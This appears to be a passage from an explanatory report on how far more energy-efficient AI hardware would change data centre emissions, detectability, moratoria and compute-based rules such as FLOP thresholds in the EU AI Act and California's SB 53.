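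People who live near gas turbines could gain the most from more efficient hardware. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near xAI's Colossus after the company installed turbines there. With hardware 100 times as efficient, Colossus would have needed about 3 MW. Its first grid connection reportedly supplied more than that, so xAI would have had no reason to bring in turbines.

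Using electricity more efficiently would not remove the emissions from making the equipment. Sasha Luccioni and two colleagues estimated in 2022 that training BLOOM, an openly released language model, caused emissions equivalent to about 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide, 22% of which came from making the servers and chips. If the electricity used had fallen 100-fold, the total would have fallen by only about 77%, and nearly all of the remaining emissions would have come from manufacturing. Google's engineers reported in 2025 that over 70% of the lifetime emissions of the company's AI chips come from running them, so a 100-fold cut in electricity use would reduce the total by at least 69%.

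These shares depend heavily on the local grid. BLOOM's developers trained it in France, where most electricity is nuclear. On a grid powered mainly by coal, manufacturing would account for a much smaller share of total emissions, and improving efficiency would cut emissions more.

Van de Graaf cites projections that data centres will use more than half a million tonnes of copper a year by 2030, about 2% of world demand, and more than a tenth of the world's gallium. Efficient hardware would reduce some of this demand, because a site drawing less power needs fewer cables and transformers. It would also save water, because most of AI's water use occurs at the power plants that supply its electricity, and the rest is mainly for cooling.

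If energy were free but efficiency did not improve, companies would have no reason to limit their use of electricity. If the energy came from solar farms averaging 10 watts per square metre, each gigawatt would need about 100 square kilometres of land. Carbon emissions could still fall to almost nothing if the source were clean.

Waste heat is a local problem today, but it would become a global one if AI's power use kept growing for long enough. Greenhouse gases now trap roughly 1,500 terawatts of extra heat. If AI's power capacity kept doubling every year from its 2025 level, it would reach 1,500 terawatts in under 16 years. This comparison assumes a source such as fusion, which would add heat to the planet, since solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. The scenario is highly speculative because shortages of chips, money or customers would almost certainly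 stop the growth much earlier.

### How power makes computing visible

A government can detect a large AI data centre without entering it. The developer applies for a grid connection and often for air permits, and the finished site needs substations and rows of outdoor cooling machinery. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how analysts recognise this equipment from above. In 2025 an aerial survey photographed 35 turbines at xAI's Colossus, where the company had permission to install 15. Satellite images showed builders still laying foundations at a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, less than three weeks before its owner announced that the steel structures were complete.

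Such images give only a rough idea of how much computing a site contains, because the chips can't be seen from outside. Epoch AI's method, which counts cooling units, put Colossus at 200 to 500 MW and works best above roughly 50 to 100 MW. Analysts find it much easier to monitor a known site than to discover a new one. Epoch AI has warned that many smaller sites could add up to a significant amount of computing, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

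A large efficiency gain would move today's biggest sites into that less visible group. Epoch AI lists Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest by power, with 1,037 MW for its computing equipment. After a hundredfold gain, the site could do the same work with about 10 MW, the capacity of two of the 20 halls planned at Ajman. The smaller power draw is a supported inference, but it is only plausible that governments would lose track of such a site, because its owner would still have to buy and install hundreds of thousands of chips. If the owner kept using a gigawatt to do 100 times the work, the site would be as visible as before.

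Governments may not sign international agreements to limit AI unless they can check that others comply. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ten ways to check, including monitoring electricity use for signs of large GPU clusters and looking for undeclared data centres by their heat and appearance. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest comparing the sites a country declares with information about its power grid. But they caution that grid data are of little use for working out what a data centre is computing, and that countries consider detailed maps of their grids sensitive.

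Proposals based on chip records depend much less on energy use. Harack and colleagues describe a registry that would give each AI chip a unique identity and record its owner. Inspectors could mark chips with glitter and photograph the pattern, which would be hard to copy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) recommends tracking chips rather than data centres because many data centres don't train AI and only a few companies can make the chips.

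A chip that used a hundredth of the power would still count as one entry in the registry. Harack and colleagues also assumed that developers could spread training over many small sites, so their scheme doesn't rely on large ones. They think that states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI in mobile devices such as weapons, which low-energy chips would make more capable. A registry might also miss a new kind of hardware made in different factories, though this is speculative.

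### Permits and moratoria as a brake

American communities have begun to restrict data centres, mostly for reasons unrelated to what the AI can do. On 14 July 2026 New York became the first to impose a statewide pause. Governor Kathy Hochul stopped environmental permits for data centres of 50 MW or more for up to a year, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). The order itself sets no deadline and lasts until the state finishes an environmental study, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the legislature had already passed a broader bill covering sites above 20 MW, which Hochul had not yet signed, and that Maine's governor had vetoed a similar bill in April.

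Local governments went further. Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. In November's elections, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Almost all passed. Ten Ohio cities and villages changed their charters to restrict large sites, several with more than 70% of the vote. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have also called for pauses.

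In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) attributes the votes to anger over utility bills and pollution. The evidence on bills is mixed. Ostrovsky cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study in which states with growing electricity demand tended to have lower retail prices, although wholesale prices in some regions have since risen sharply. Much of the opposition could plausibly fade if data centres used a hundredth of the power, but this is far from certain because some voters also object to the land use, the tax breaks or AI itself.

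Some people who want AI to develop more slowly may welcome these restrictions as an unintended way to slow it. Each delayed site postpones some computation, which could give safety researchers more time. MIRI argues that AI's abilities are outpacing the tests for them, and that evaluators might catch up if an international agreement slowed progress. Permit delays could have a similar effect without an agreement between rival governments.

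New York's pause on data centres only weakly limits AI scaling, and it doesn't target the most dangerous uses of AI. The permit rule depends on a site's power, so it covers a 60 MW site used to recommend videos but not a 40 MW site used to train a risky model. Companies can also build elsewhere, and Fedasiuk expects blocked sites to get built somewhere and would like American companies to build some of them abroad. Nearly 12 GW of data centre requests were waiting for grid connections in New York in May, according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center*, but many such requests are speculative. CSIS describes the Northeast as a region with little data centre development. A pause in Texas would matter much more, since CSIS expects Texas and Virginia together to host 34% of American capacity in 2030.

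Many officials intend these pauses to be temporary. Jackson and Bernard (2026), in *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*, treat them as time to study the issue and write proper rules. Singapore similarly stopped approving data centres in 2019 and now allows them under strict efficiency standards. Such rules can protect the grid and water supply, but an industry with very efficient chips would meet them easily, so rules about the models themselves would better address concerns about dangerous models.

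### Limits counted in FLOP

Some laws already regulate models according to the computation used to train them. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

Energy efficiency doesn't affect these thresholds because they are set in FLOP. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use a hundredth of the electricity on hardware 100 times as efficient, but the same rules would apply.

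Better algorithms weaken the thresholds, because a developer can reach the same ability with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 10²⁵ in two years and 4 × 10²³ in five, well below both limits. Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's training runs suggests that most of the Claude models released in 2026 would already fall below California's threshold.

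| What a rule counts | Example | If hardware becomes 100 times as energy-efficient | If algorithms need 100 times less computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | New York's 50 MW limit | A 50 MW site can do the work of a 5 GW site today | A 50 MW site can do 100 times as many tasks |
| Chips | A registry of AI chips | No change, if the chips are no faster | A hundredth of the chips can train an equally able model |
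| Training computation | California's 10²⁶ FLOP | No change | An equally able model takes 10²⁴ FLOP |

MIRI calls training computation a useful but imperfect proxy for a model's abilities, and expects governments to change which hardware they monitor as algorithms improve. Governments could also lower the FLOP thresholds, but each reduction would apply the rules to more developers, including many whose models pose little risk. Testing what a model can do would avoid this problem, though evaluators would need better tests than they have now. Until then, a FLOP threshold can help regulators decide which models to examine first, as long as they don't treat every model below it as safe.
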